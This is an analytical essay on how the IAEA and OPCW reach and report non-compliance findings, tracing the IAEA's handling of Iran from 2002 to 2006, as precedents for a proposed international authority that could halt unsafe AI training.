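# IAEA and OPCW non-compliance findings as precedents for an authority that could halt AI training

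## What would an AI trigger authority decide, and why study these two agencies?

A conditional AI safety treaty is a proposed agreement under which states would halt potentially unsafe AI training once a designated body, the trigger authority, judged the risk too high. Its proponents chiefly fear loss of control, in which people could no longer direct or stop an advanced AI system. No trigger authority exists, but two organisations do comparable work on weapons: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Their inspectors establish what states have done, and governments then judge the findings. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006 and again in 2026. Under a 2018 mandate, the OPCW's staff have named those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria.

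### The judgement that the treaty would delegate

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, set out the idea in *Time* in November 2024. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would agree to stop any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to loss of control. The Observatory built on "if-then commitments", which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers had recommended in *Science* that year. These commitments take effect only if testers find specified dangerous capabilities in a leading AI system. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, would decide how close is too close. The Observatory chose them because they know how to evaluate models and, as public bodies, are independent of the mostly private companies that build them. It admitted that the decision would remain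 difficult whoever made it.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), two of them members of the Existential Risk Observatory, then developed the idea into a list of provisions in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. They proposed a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a training run would come under oversight. The institutes would set and revise the threshold and test models during development, with access to the models' inner workings. If they judged a risk unacceptable, member states would have to make sure that development paused. The criterion for a pause was broader than in the essay, which was about loss of control. The Observatory, announcing the paper, described a pause for risks "including loss of control", and the paper itself also counts other malfunctions and malicious use.

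A trigger authority would have to exercise judgement about what risk is unacceptable, even if the treaty gave it a number to apply. The 2024 essay suggested letting developers go on building general AI if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below 0.002% a year, which it described as the threshold society accepts for nuclear reactors. Scholefield and colleagues cite a different nuclear figure, a US regulatory goal of less than one chance in 10,000 a year of damage to a reactor's core. That is 0.01%, five times as high. The gap between the two numbers is probably a smaller problem than measuring the risk in the first place. Reactor engineers can build up an estimate from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI evaluators have no comparable record of failures. Scholefield and colleagues describe AI evaluation methods as immature, because a change in the wording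 of a test prompt can shift the result a good deal and nobody can list in advance every way a model might cause harm. The UK's institute has also warned that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

Membership is also in question. The essay listed China among the countries with an AI safety institute. A few months later, Scholefield and colleagues noted that China had no official national institute, although other researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work.

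### Four steps from evidence to consequence

It helps to break the path from a suspicion to a response into four steps:

1. A technical body gathers evidence, by inspecting sites, analysing samples or, for AI, testing models.
2. The technical body states a finding: what it has established, and how surely.
3. A political organ, meaning a body of member states that votes, makes a determination. In the weapons treaties this is a formal decision that a state has broken its obligations.
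4. A consequence follows, such as a report to the Security Council, sanctions or a halt to training.

Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, describes nearly the same sequence as the standard theory of arms control. Findlay, a former Australian diplomat, adds that treaties tend to cover evidence gathering at length and the rest in a few lines. Governments prefer this because they know that any procedure they write for others may one day apply to them, and they worry about malicious or retaliatory accusations. The outcome of a case then depends on the evidence, on which states sit on the political organ that year, and on their other disputes.

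The IAEA, the OPCW and the AI proposals assign these steps to different bodies. At the IAEA, the staff gather evidence and state findings, a board of states makes the determination, and the Security Council controls the heavier consequences. The OPCW divides the work similarly, except that its members have asked the staff to name the culprit in their findings. Scholefield and colleagues would give the AI safety institutes both the finding and the determination, because the institutes' judgment that a risk is unacceptable would oblige states to act, with no vote in between. States would keep the last step because only they can enforce a pause. Article IV of a rival draft treaty would go further and let an international agency order the pause.

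### The IAEA and what states owe it

The IAEA dates from 1957. It had 178 member states in 2024, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which examines both agencies for lessons about governing AI. The permanent staff, or Secretariat, includes the inspectors and works under a Director General. The board appoints the Director General for four-year terms with the approval of the wider membership. Under Article VII of the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, the Director General is subject to the control of the board, which consists of governments. Yet neither the Director General nor the staff may take instructions from anyone outside the agency, and every member state promises not to try to influence them.

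The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 member states. Thirteen hold their seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, and the other 22 serve two-year elected terms under regional quotas. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. A simple majority of those present and voting is enough to find that a state has broken its obligations, whereas setting a budget takes two thirds. However, Findlay writes that governors strongly prefer consensus, which local diplomats call the "Spirit of Vienna", and usually vote only once consensus has plainly failed.

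All member states meet once a year in the General Conference, which elects the 22 rotating members of the board. The Conference also approves most of the reports that the agency must submit to the United Nations. The Statute exempts reports of non-compliance from this approval, so the full membership cannot hold one back.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires every party without nuclear weapons to conclude a separate safeguards agreement with the IAEA. This agreement gives inspectors access to the country's nuclear sites. The state must report its nuclear material and how it uses it, declare the facilities where it processes and stores the material, and keep national accounts that inspectors can check. Inspectors try to confirm that nobody has diverted declared material to weapons and that the state has no undeclared material or activities.

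A government can break its agreement without building anything like a bomb, for instance by failing to report a uranium import. Member states have never agreed how serious such a failure must be to count as non-compliance. The Secretariat's glossary defines the term as a violation of a safeguards agreement, which Findlay rightly calls circular.

### Article XII.C, step by step

One paragraph of the Statute, Article XII.C, governs what happens after inspectors discover a breach. It runs as follows:

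1. The inspectors "shall report any non-compliance to the Director General".
2. The Director General "shall thereupon transmit the report" to the board.
3. The board calls on the state to put right at once any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred".
4. The board "shall report the non-compliance" to the Security Council, the UN General Assembly and every IAEA member.
5. If the state does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the board may cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference may also suspend a persistent violator, by a two-thirds vote on the board's recommendation.

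The penalties look oddly mild because the drafters expected the agency to spend most of its time supplying nuclear projects, and they wrote the article for states that received such help. In practice, it later came to cover all safeguards agreements. A country that receives little help from the IAEA has little to lose under the fifth step, so the procedure relies mainly on the report to the Security Council.

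Findlay thinks it was always naive to read the procedure literally, as one in which an inspector sees a violation and a report goes to New York with nobody entitled to stop it. The way the agency works supports his view. An inspector who finds a discrepancy briefs a section head, who informs a division director and the Deputy Director General for Safeguards, a post that the Statute does not mention. The deputy decides whether the matter should go to the Director General. At each level, officials may try to settle it with the state first.

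In the North Korean case in the early 1990s, the first gap inspectors found between the declared nuclear material and their own measurements was 60 grams. The IAEA did not normally treat anything under 100 grams as a discrepancy. Olli Heinonen, one of the inspectors, wanted the Director General to know anyway, because he strongly suspected there was more and the North Koreans had been evasive. The staff argued at length before reporting it to him. Article XII.C, read literally, does not allow for that argument, but the argument probably mattered more than the article's wording.

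The Director General can also choose to summon the ambassador, write to a minister or fly to the capital before putting anything in writing to the board. There are decent reasons to start quietly, since some breaches are innocent mistakes and the Secretariat may be wrong. But this delays action, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the Director General is being patient or is reluctant to act.

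The third step gives the board discretion. The board must report non-compliance only if it "finds" that it has occurred, so without a finding it has no duty to report to the Security Council. The article also sets no deadline for the report. In September 2005 the board found Iran in non-compliance but left the timing of its report for later, as the international lawyer Frederic Kirgis explained in *Iran's Resumption of its Nuclear Program*, an American Society of International Law commentary.

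Article 19 of the standard safeguards agreement loosens the procedure further. The board "may" report a state if it finds that the agency cannot verify that no diversion has taken place. Unlike the Statute, Article 19 makes the report optional and does not require the board to find that the state did anything wrong. A third route, Article III.B.4 of the Statute, obliges the agency to notify the Security Council of any question within the Council's competence. Findlay suggests that this route would suit a case with strong suspicions but no conclusive proof.

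The difference between proving a breach and failing to exclude one matters for AI. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But they tie the pause to a judgement that the model *does* pose such a risk, which puts the burden on the institutes. With many models, testers could be neither convinced of safety nor able to demonstrate a danger. The researchers whose work they review disagree about the burden of proof. Some want developers to supply positive evidence of safety, while another assumes that policymakers will have to prove danger and looks for tests that would persuade them. If a treaty didn't specify who bears the burden, its trigger authority would have to decide during a crisis.

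### The Security Council and the veto

Under the IAEA Statute, the board "reports" a state to the Security Council, though diplomats and journalists usually say it "refers" the state. The agency's lawyers have preferred "report" because "refer" sounds like handing the case over, which the board does not do. IAEA inspectors keep working on the case, and the Director General often reports to both the board and the Council.

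The Council has fifteen members and, unlike the IAEA, can impose obligations on a state against its will. It can also choose not to act, as it did for some years with North Korea. Its mildest response is a presidential statement, which expresses the Council's general view but is not binding. It can go further and pass a resolution telling the state to cooperate with inspectors. If the Council acts under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, its demands bind every UN member, and it can add economic sanctions or, at the extreme, authorise military force.

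Such decisions need nine votes, and under Article 27 of the Charter, which the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* reproduces, they also need the agreement of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Any of the five can veto a resolution by voting against it, but an abstention does not block it. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, an article on Council procedure, gives the example of a resolution that passed in 2020 with only one permanent member in favour. The veto also does not apply to procedural votes, as Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* explains.

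The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes, mainly those on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI. It has no such rule for Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself or an ally. The two countries that the Observatory considers indispensable to an AI treaty, the United States and China, both hold vetoes, so a treaty that relied on the Security Council to enforce a halt could not enforce it against either of them.

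### The OPCW and the ban on use

The OPCW's designers modelled it on the IAEA. It carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997 and had 193 parties when Wasil and colleagues wrote. Under Article I, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. The ban on use therefore holds in wartime, even for a state that has come under chemical attack. The Convention also binds all parties equally, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a few recognised nuclear powers to keep their arsenals.

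The OPCW's organs resemble the IAEA's. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a Technical Secretariat carries out inspections under a Director-General, who serves a four-year term, renewable once. Its staff have much the same guarantee of independence as the IAEA's. The full membership elects 41 states to the Executive Council for two-year terms, by region and with some regard to the size of their chemical industries. The full membership meets annually as the Conference of the States Parties, which is the highest organ and can issue guidelines to both the Executive Council and the Secretariat.

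The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a lower threshold for reporting by staff than the IAEA Statute does. IAEA inspectors must report non-compliance, while OPCW staff must inform the Executive Council of any "doubts, ambiguities or uncertainties about compliance" from their verification work that they could not resolve with the state concerned. The OPCW duty is easier to fulfil because an official can report a doubt without accusing anyone.

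It is harder, however, to get the OPCW's Executive Council to act. Decisions of substance need the votes of two thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41, so fourteen states can block a decision by voting against it, abstaining or not attending. On the IAEA's board, abstentions don't count against a resolution. The board's September 2005 resolution on Iran passed by 22 to 1 with 12 abstentions. Under the OPCW's rule, a board of 35 would have needed 24 votes, and the resolution would have failed. The OPCW's Conference is a little more flexible, because it can decide by two thirds of those present and voting. It first seeks consensus, and if an issue comes to a vote, the chairman must defer the vote for 24 hours while delegates look for a compromise.

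When compliance is in doubt, the Executive Council consults the state and may ask it to correct the problem by a set date. If the state fails to do so, Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the Conference to restrict or suspend the state's rights, but not to expel it. The Conference can also recommend collective measures to the other parties where a violation threatens serious damage to the Convention's purpose. Both organs must bring cases "of particular gravity" to the attention of the General Assembly and the Security Council, and the same five states can veto action in the Security Council. The text again uses "shall", but the duty depends on how grave the member states think the case is.

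Article VIII does not instruct the staff to work out who carried out a chemical attack. That question hardly arises in much of the IAEA's work, because the state that signed the safeguards agreement is responsible for the material on its territory. In a civil war, however, several forces may have had the opportunity to carry out a chemical attack, and investigators can prove that people died of sarin without showing who released it. Attribution, the naming of the perpetrator, is then a separate finding that is far more dangerous for the government in question.

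### Why these two cases belong together

Findlay judged in 2015 that the IAEA had more experience of non-compliance than all other multilateral arms control bodies combined. The OPCW then had a single case, Syria. Neither agency has done quite what an AI trigger authority would do. Their inspectors examine what one state already did, and a finding against that state is an accusation. An AI safety institute would have to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet, and its finding would stop work in every signatory country, including those that had kept all the rules. The two agencies are a precedent only for the position of the technical staff, who know that governments will have to act, or find a reason not to, because of a word in their report.

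In the Iranian case, IAEA staff avoided the term "non-compliance". Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's Director General, instead told the board in November 2003 that Iran had committed "breaches" of its obligations. The agency's lawyers saw no difference in meaning between the two terms, but several governments, led by the United States, wanted to use a formal finding of non-compliance under Article XII.C to send the case straight to the Security Council. ElBaradei later explained that he had avoided the term so as not to prejudice the board. Findlay approves of the general practice because he thinks governments should bear the responsibility for declaring a state in violation.

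By contrast, the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties voted in 2018 to have the Secretariat identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Until then, the Secretariat could report that an attack had taken place without saying who was responsible. Governments that disliked the findings could no longer rely on mild wording, and they criticized the investigators and their methods instead.

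## Why did the IAEA take until 2006 to report Iran to the Security Council?

On 14 August 2002, an Iranian opposition group said at a press conference in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council on 4 February 2006. The investigation had by then lasted more than three years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. The board had moved much faster on North Korea in 1993. According to Findlay, it determined non-compliance about five weeks after its first resolution on the inspectors' doubts, and the report reached the Security Council within another week.

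Iran's concealment explains roughly the first fifteen months of the delay. By November 2003 inspectors had documented the breaches that the board eventually acted on. After that, governments chose to delay, with some encouragement from ElBaradei.

### Natanz, Kalaye and the missing gas

Natanz turned out to be a site for enriching uranium, which means raising its proportion of the isotope uranium-235. Gas centrifuges do this by spinning uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous compound, at very high speed. Many power stations run on lightly enriched uranium, but highly enriched uranium can be used as the explosive material in a bomb. At Arak, Iran was building a plant to make heavy water for a type of reactor whose spent fuel can yield plutonium, the other bomb material.

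Several governments had been telling the IAEA about possible undeclared work in Iran since the early 1990s. Findlay thinks the agency could act in 2002 because the new allegations were public and specific. ElBaradei raised them that September with Gholam Reza Aghazadeh, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, and the two agreed on a visit in October. Iran delayed it until 21 February 2003, giving what ElBaradei remembered as "a long list of excuses". By then, North Korea had just left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States was about to invade Iraq, and the agency had few inspectors to spare.

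ElBaradei described what he saw at Natanz in his first written report to the board, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). The site had a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges, with more than 100 casings already in place, and a commercial plant under construction that would hold over 50,000. Iran had broken no rule by building them in secret, because its arrangements with the agency did not require it to describe a new facility until 180 days before nuclear material went in. Every other country with such arrangements had agreed to declare a facility once it decided to build it. Iran accepted that rule a few days after ElBaradei's visit.

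Inspectors could prove an older, more mundane breach. In 1991 Iran imported 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium without telling the IAEA, and it admitted this only after the supplier country confirmed the sale. Iran argued that the shipment fell below a reporting threshold of one "effective kilogram", a unit that counts natural uranium at a small fraction of its weight. The IAEA replied that this threshold determines only whether a state must give notice before an import. Iran had to report the import itself, whatever its size.

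The inspectors suspected that some of this uranium had gone into centrifuges. They wanted to visit the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran, where Iran admitted making centrifuge parts but denied using nuclear material. They also wanted to take environmental samples, which can pick up microscopic particles of uranium long after an experiment has ended. Iran refused at first because it considered such visits obligatory only under an Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that gives inspectors wider access than a safeguards agreement alone. It let them into part of the workshop in March and all of it in May, but did not allow sampling. When they took samples in August, they noticed "considerable modification of the premises" since March. According to the IAEA's August 2003 report, Iran said it was converting a storage building into a laboratory. ElBaradei warned the board that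 the changes might affect the accuracy of the samples.

They still contained particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. Inspectors had also found such particles at Natanz. Iran said the contamination had arrived on imported centrifuge parts, and the agency began checking this with other countries.

Some 1.9 kilograms of the imported uranium hexafluoride were missing from two small cylinders. Iran blamed leaking valves and summer temperatures of up to 55°C in the storeroom. But centrifuge experts working for the agency had concluded that nobody could have reached the level of technology at Natanz from published information and computer simulation without testing centrifuges with the gas. Confronted with this, Iranian officials changed their account of when the programme began from 1997 to 1985, and admitted receiving centrifuge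 drawings through a foreign intermediary in about 1987. They kept denying that they had tested with gas until October, when Iran acknowledged that the missing 1.9 kilograms had gone into centrifuges at the Kalaye workshop.

### What ElBaradei told the board

In his June 2003 report, ElBaradei wrote that Iran "has failed to meet its obligations under its Safeguards Agreement" and listed the failures. Britain told the board that this was a "clear finding" and called the report "disturbing" (Iran Watch, *Statement by the United Kingdom on the IAEA Director General's Report*, 2003). Iran offered a "friendly criticism", suggesting that the report's format only appeared factual and that the report could have been fairer (Iran Watch, *Statement by Iran to the IAEA Board of Governors*, 2003).

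The United States had been lobbying other members for an immediate finding of non-compliance and wanted ElBaradei to prepare the way by using the term himself. He declined, saying that verification was still in progress. *IAEA not ready to take Iran to UN*, a Reuters story carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, reported that one diplomat pointed out that ElBaradei had not written "violation", and another said the matter was "still at the technical level". The board expressed concern on 19 June but stopped short of declaring Iran in violation, as Paul Kerr noted in *IAEA Presses Iran to Comply With Nuclear Safeguards*.

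On 12 September the board gave Iran until the end of October to correct its failures, called on it to suspend enrichment, and asked ElBaradei for a report that would let the board draw "definitive conclusions". John Bolton, the US official responsible for arms control, took this phrase as code for reporting Iran to the Security Council, but Findlay found nobody in Vienna who read it that way.

The deadline nevertheless had an effect. On 16 October Hassan Rouhani, the secretary of Iran's national security council, promised ElBaradei full disclosure. Five days later the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany (the EU3) agreed the Tehran declaration with Iran. Iran pledged to cooperate fully, to accept an Additional Protocol, and to suspend enrichment and reprocessing voluntarily "as defined by the IAEA". Reprocessing is the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel. The ministers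 had not consulted ElBaradei about leaving the definition to him. Without their knowledge, he had told the Iranians that it would cover more than the EU3 expected, including a ban on feeding gas into centrifuges.

In November 2003, the IAEA reported what Iran had disclosed. Iran had been developing centrifuge enrichment for 18 years and laser enrichment for 12. It had enriched small amounts of uranium by both methods and separated a small amount of plutonium. ElBaradei wrote that Iran had concealed many of its activities, "with resultant breaches of its obligation to comply" with its safeguards agreement, and that this policy of concealment had continued until the previous month. Most of the breaches involved limited quantities of nuclear material, but they concerned the most sensitive parts of the nuclear fuel cycle.

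Two pages of ElBaradei's report were as severe as anything the agency had written about a member state that was still cooperating, but the sentence that followed overshadowed them. ElBaradei wrote that to date there was "no evidence" that the previously undeclared material and activities "were related to a nuclear weapons programme". He immediately added that, because of Iran's pattern of concealment, the agency would need some time before it could conclude that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful.

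Together, the two sentences mean only that inspectors had not found a link between certain activities and a weapon, and that they had just begun to check disclosures that were a few weeks old. The Carnegie Endowment (2003), a research institute in Washington, quoted the first sentence and added "Not yet, anyway." After the report leaked, the press accounts collected in the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Report on Iran, excerpts and reaction, November 12-13* said the agency had found no evidence so far that Iran had "sought to build a nuclear bomb", a broader claim about Iran's intentions.

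Kenneth Brill, the US governor on the board, read out a statement accusing the IAEA of "dismissing important facts that have been disclosed by its own investigation". He said the agency would need time to repair the damage to its credibility. ElBaradei replied that the agency's reputation had risen since Iraq "because of our objectivity".

Findlay judges the sentence technically true, unnecessary and insensitive to the political mood on the board. He also reports a suggestion that ElBaradei, a lawyer, was using "evidence" to mean "proof". That would explain the wording, since eighteen years of hidden enrichment work are evidence, in the ordinary sense of the word, that a government wants a bomb, even though they don't prove it. Two years later Iran handed over a 15-page document on casting and machining enriched uranium metal into hemispheres, a shape the agency linked to weapon components.

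### "Breach" or "non-compliance"

ElBaradei had asked the agency's legal office whether he had to use the word "non-compliance". The lawyers examined the Statute, the different types of safeguards agreement and the earlier cases, and advised that the Director General was free to avoid the term. They also thought that he could choose the timing of any report to the board, or decide not to make one. This was a generous reading of Article XII.C, which says that inspectors "shall" report non-compliance to the Director General, who "shall" then send the report to the board.

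Laura Rockwood, a specialist in the agency's law, told Findlay that the question had never come up before because in Iraq, Romania and North Korea the board had broadly agreed about what had happened and that the Security Council should know. In 1992 Hans Blix, ElBaradei's predecessor, had spoken of non-compliance over 100 milligrams of plutonium that Romania's former communist government had separated. In 2003 the board was split over using the word. Washington pressed for it, while other states pressed the secretariat to leave it out, according to Olli Heinonen, the inspector from the North Korean case.

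Critics concluded that ElBaradei had let politics influence a technical report. Australia's delegation made this argument in a paper to the board in November 2003, and an international commission on non-proliferation repeated it in 2009. The critics argued that if the facts amount to non-compliance, the staff should say so and leave the consequences to the board, because an official who chooses a milder word based on how governments might vote is starting to make their decision for them.

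ElBaradei had political reasons for caution. He had been unable to prevent the invasion of Iraq and was deeply affected by it. He feared that Iran would follow North Korea out of the treaty if pressed too hard. Even his sympathisers say he wanted to give diplomacy more time. Peter Jenkins, Britain's governor on the board, recalled that before the vote of September 2005 ElBaradei "made no secret of his self-assigned mission" to save member states from a step he opposed. Jenkins thought this private campaign had reduced the number of votes for the resolution from members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large grouping of mostly developing countries. Findlay doubts this, because Iran was also lobbying those members and they tended to side with a fellow member anyway.

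The defence of the IAEA staff for not using the word "non-compliance" is that it had no agreed threshold, so using it would have meant ruling on a dispute between member states. On this view, the staff were right to describe the failures in detail and leave the label to the board, because the decision wasn't theirs. ElBaradei weakened this defence by insisting that "breach" was the tougher word, a claim Findlay finds implausible.

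The defence of ElBaradei is more convincing than the criticism on his omission of the term "non-compliance". His November 2003 report did not prevent the governors from finding Iran non-compliant, and they cited it when they did so in 2005. The sentence about evidence is harder to defend as restraint, since nobody had required him to comment on Iran's purposes, and his private lobbying of governors was political. He probably had no neutral wording available, because Washington was demanding the term and others were demanding its omission, so either version of the report would have helped one side.

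His wording probably influenced the IAEA board, as he had expected. In its resolution of 26 November 2003, the board used his vocabulary, declaring that it "strongly deplores Iran's past failures and breaches", but did not find Iran in non-compliance.

### Two years of deferral

The November resolution warned that if any "further serious Iranian failures" came to light, the board would meet immediately to consider all its options. This resembles the if-then commitments that AI researchers later recommended, but the board had not defined "serious" and had promised only to meet.

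The first test came in February 2004, when ElBaradei reported that Iran had left details of its centrifuge research out of its supposedly complete disclosure. He called the omission "a matter of serious concern". The governors discussed it at their regularly scheduled March meeting. Findlay draws here on a history of the case by Nima Gerami and Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department at the time. They describe a split among the Western members. The United States, Australia, Canada and Japan wanted strong condemnation, while the EU3, who usually wrote the first draft, preferred mild language so as "not to upset the applecart". The United States and Iran each privately asked ElBaradei to help with the wording. The board settled on a resolution that both could accept and again put off deciding whether Iran was in non-compliance.

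Delegates had begun to practise dilution, weakening a finding's effect through softer wording, delay or the removal of its consequence, without disputing the facts. Hardly anyone on the board denied that Iran had hidden uranium and enriched some of it, but members argued over adjectives and what to do next. Iran wanted its case off the March 2004 agenda, and the European Union supported the request to encourage Iran. ElBaradei insisted that the case stay on the agenda until Iran had answered all the questions.

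In June 2004 the board deplored Iran's lack of "full, timely, and proactive cooperation". Iran responded by making and testing centrifuges again, and the Tehran deal collapsed. In September the board said it would decide in November whether further steps were appropriate, which Gerami and Goldschmidt read as an implicit threat to find Iran non-compliant.

The threat led instead to another deal, the Paris agreement of November 2004. Iran promised the EU3 a fuller suspension, this time carefully defined, and in return the EU3 would not support a referral to the Security Council. Negotiations began on a long-term settlement. Iran signed the day before ElBaradei circulated his next report, and Findlay had the impression that Iran was gaming the system. Both camps could quote the report. According to a summary by RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, the agency had accounted for all the material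 Iran had declared but could not yet conclude that there was no undeclared material. ElBaradei also repeated that Iran had committed "many breaches" up to October 2003. The board welcomed the Paris agreement and again deferred its determination.

In the first half of 2005, for the first time in two years, the secretariat issued no written report on Iran. Goldschmidt instead briefed the board orally in March and June, and each discussion ended with conclusions by the chairman rather than a resolution. ElBaradei apparently chose this course with the EU3's support, presumably to avoid disturbing the negotiations. This mattered because the board had, at Washington's suggestion, made the written reports on Iran public from the start, which gave journalists and opposing governments a text to cite. A closed briefing gave them much less to cite, even when it contained the same facts.

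The secretariat kept its findings accurate throughout. But while the states that did not want a vote were still negotiating, it stopped presenting those findings in the form that tended to lead to one.

### September 2005: a determination without a report

Iranians elected Mahmoud Ahmadinejad president in June 2005. In August Iran removed the agency's seals at its uranium conversion plant near Esfahan and restarted work there. The plant turns processed uranium ore into uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges need. On 11 August the board urged Iran to reverse the decision, but Iran ignored the request.

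Restarting the plant did not break the safeguards agreement, because the suspension was, in the board's words, a "voluntary, non legally binding confidence building measure". The inspectors had not discovered anything dramatic either. In his report of 2 September, ElBaradei called Iran's full transparency "indispensable and overdue" and wrote that important questions remained open after two and a half years of intensive inspection. But the breaches he listed dated from before October 2003, and he noted good progress in correcting them. The change was that the EU3, which until then had done the most to protect Iran from a finding of non-compliance, had lost patience.

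The EU3 drafted a resolution to report Iran to the Security Council. China and Russia objected that the IAEA could resolve the case by itself, and the EU3 took the report out. The IAEA's resolution of 24 September 2005 has three operative paragraphs that show how the compromise worked:

1. The board found that Iran's "many failures and breaches", as detailed in the report of November 2003, constituted non-compliance under Article XII.C.
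2. It also found that Iran's history of concealment and the resulting lack of confidence raised questions within the competence of the Security Council.
3. It asked ElBaradei to go on reporting to the board, which would "address the timing and content of the report required under Article XII.C" later.

In the first paragraph, the governors based their determination on a report they had received 22 months earlier, so they already had enough evidence to make the same determination in November 2003. Almost the only thing they learned in the meantime that bore on the decision was how Iran behaved in negotiations. In a single sentence of the third paragraph, they acknowledged that the Statute required a report and postponed it without setting a date.

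The board adopted the resolution by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. The ballot was confidential, but a leaked list of the votes appears in the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on Iran's 'non compliance' with NPT safeguards, September 24, 2005* (2005). The EU3, the United States and their allies voted in favour, together with India, Ghana, Singapore, Argentina, Ecuador and Peru. Venezuela cast the only vote against, and Russia, China, Brazil and South Africa were among those who abstained.

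Only a simple majority of those voting was needed, so the supporters could have lost ten of their 22 votes and still won if the abstainers had kept abstaining. They may well have had the votes to report Iran that day. The obstacle was the Security Council, where Russia and China held vetoes and where a report they had opposed in Vienna would probably have achieved little. Their veto power therefore influenced the case more than four months before it reached the Council.

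### February 2006: how the votes moved

In November 2005 the board again put off reporting Iran to the Security Council. The United States later explained, in Iran Watch's *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006), that members had deferred the report in September and November to give Iran "yet another opportunity to choose diplomacy over confrontation". The US tone had changed since June 2003, when it demanded an immediate finding. ElBaradei's November report did not mention the September determination.

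Russia proposed that Iran become part-owner of a centrifuge plant on Russian soil, which would enrich Iranian uranium hexafluoride. Iran would receive enriched fuel, while the centrifuges stayed in Russia. Kerr writes in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* that the United States and the Europeans backed this diplomacy largely to win Russian and Chinese support for reporting Iran to the Security Council if the diplomacy failed. Iran wanted to keep at least a pilot plant of its own. On 3 January 2006 it told the IAEA that it would resume centrifuge research, and about a week later it removed the seals at Natanz and two other sites. The EU3 then said the talks had reached an impasse and called for a special meeting of the IAEA board.

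On 30 January the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany agreed on a compromise. The board would ask ElBaradei to report the case to the Council, but the Council would wait until after the board's March meeting to decide on any action. The next day Heinonen, who had succeeded Goldschmidt as head of safeguards, briefed the governors on specific evidence that the programme might have a military side. On 4 February the board adopted the resolution by 27 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions.

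Dawn's *West, Russia hail IAEA resolution* (2006) described Russia as "satisfied" because the vote suspended further action for a month. The German broadcaster DW reported a late change to the text that limited the delay by requiring ElBaradei's latest report on Iran to go to the Council immediately after the March meeting. The resolution thus gave Russia and China a pause but also gave the Western states a fixed end to it, which the September resolution had lacked.

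The table shows the leaked list from the Acronym Institute alongside the February tally from Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2006). The two totals are not directly comparable because ten of the board's 35 seats changed hands between September and February.

| Vote | Members |
|---|---|
| In favour both times | Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Ecuador, France, Germany, Ghana, India, Japan, Portugal, Singapore, Slovakia, South Korea, Sweden, United States |
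| Abstained in September, in favour in February | Brazil, China, Russia, Sri Lanka, Yemen |
| Abstained both times | Algeria, South Africa |
| Against both times | Venezuela |
| On the board only in September | In favour: Hungary, Italy, Netherlands, Peru, Poland. Abstained: Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Tunisia, Vietnam |
| On the board only in February | In favour: Colombia, Egypt, Greece, Norway, Slovenia. Abstained: Belarus, Indonesia, Libya. Against: Cuba, Syria |

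Votes in favour rose from 22 to 27 because five countries that had abstained in September now voted yes. The rotation of seats did not affect the total, since five supporters left the board and five new members voted in favour. No country that sat on the board for both votes shifted in Iran's favour. Russia and China changed their votes because of the bargain of 30 January. Their change presumably made it easier for Brazil, Sri Lanka and Yemen to follow, although each may have had its own reasons.

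Findlay notes that even this resolution did not repeat the word "non-compliance" or cite the relevant part of the Statute. The board asked ElBaradei to tell the Security Council which steps the board required of Iran, and to send the Council IAEA reports and resolutions. Findlay calls the formula tortuous, but thinks it was all the board's politics would allow. Its one merit, in his view, was that it left the initiative with the board, which understood the technical questions better than the Council did. Iran regarded the resolution as a referral despite its careful wording.

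### Was the delay worth it?

The record supports the criticism that Iran used the delay to build, but only for one part of the programme, uranium conversion. In November 2003 Iran was about to start commissioning the first production line at its conversion plant, which it had designed to make 200 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride a year. The plant was ready to run by August 2005, and Kerr listed it as built in 2006. The board never got Iran to stop building the plant, and during the delay Iran acquired the means to supply its future centrifuges.

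Measured by the number of centrifuges Iran was running, two and a half years of diplomacy held enrichment almost exactly where it was. In August 2003 Iran began feeding gas into a cascade, or linked chain, of ten centrifuges at Natanz. On 15 February 2006 it was again feeding a cascade of ten, and a week later it tested a cascade of twenty without gas. This measure is narrow, because Iran resumed manufacturing centrifuges in mid-2004 and may have come out of the suspension with more parts and more experience. Still, the suspension was worth something, because it stopped Iran from running centrifuges for most of that time.

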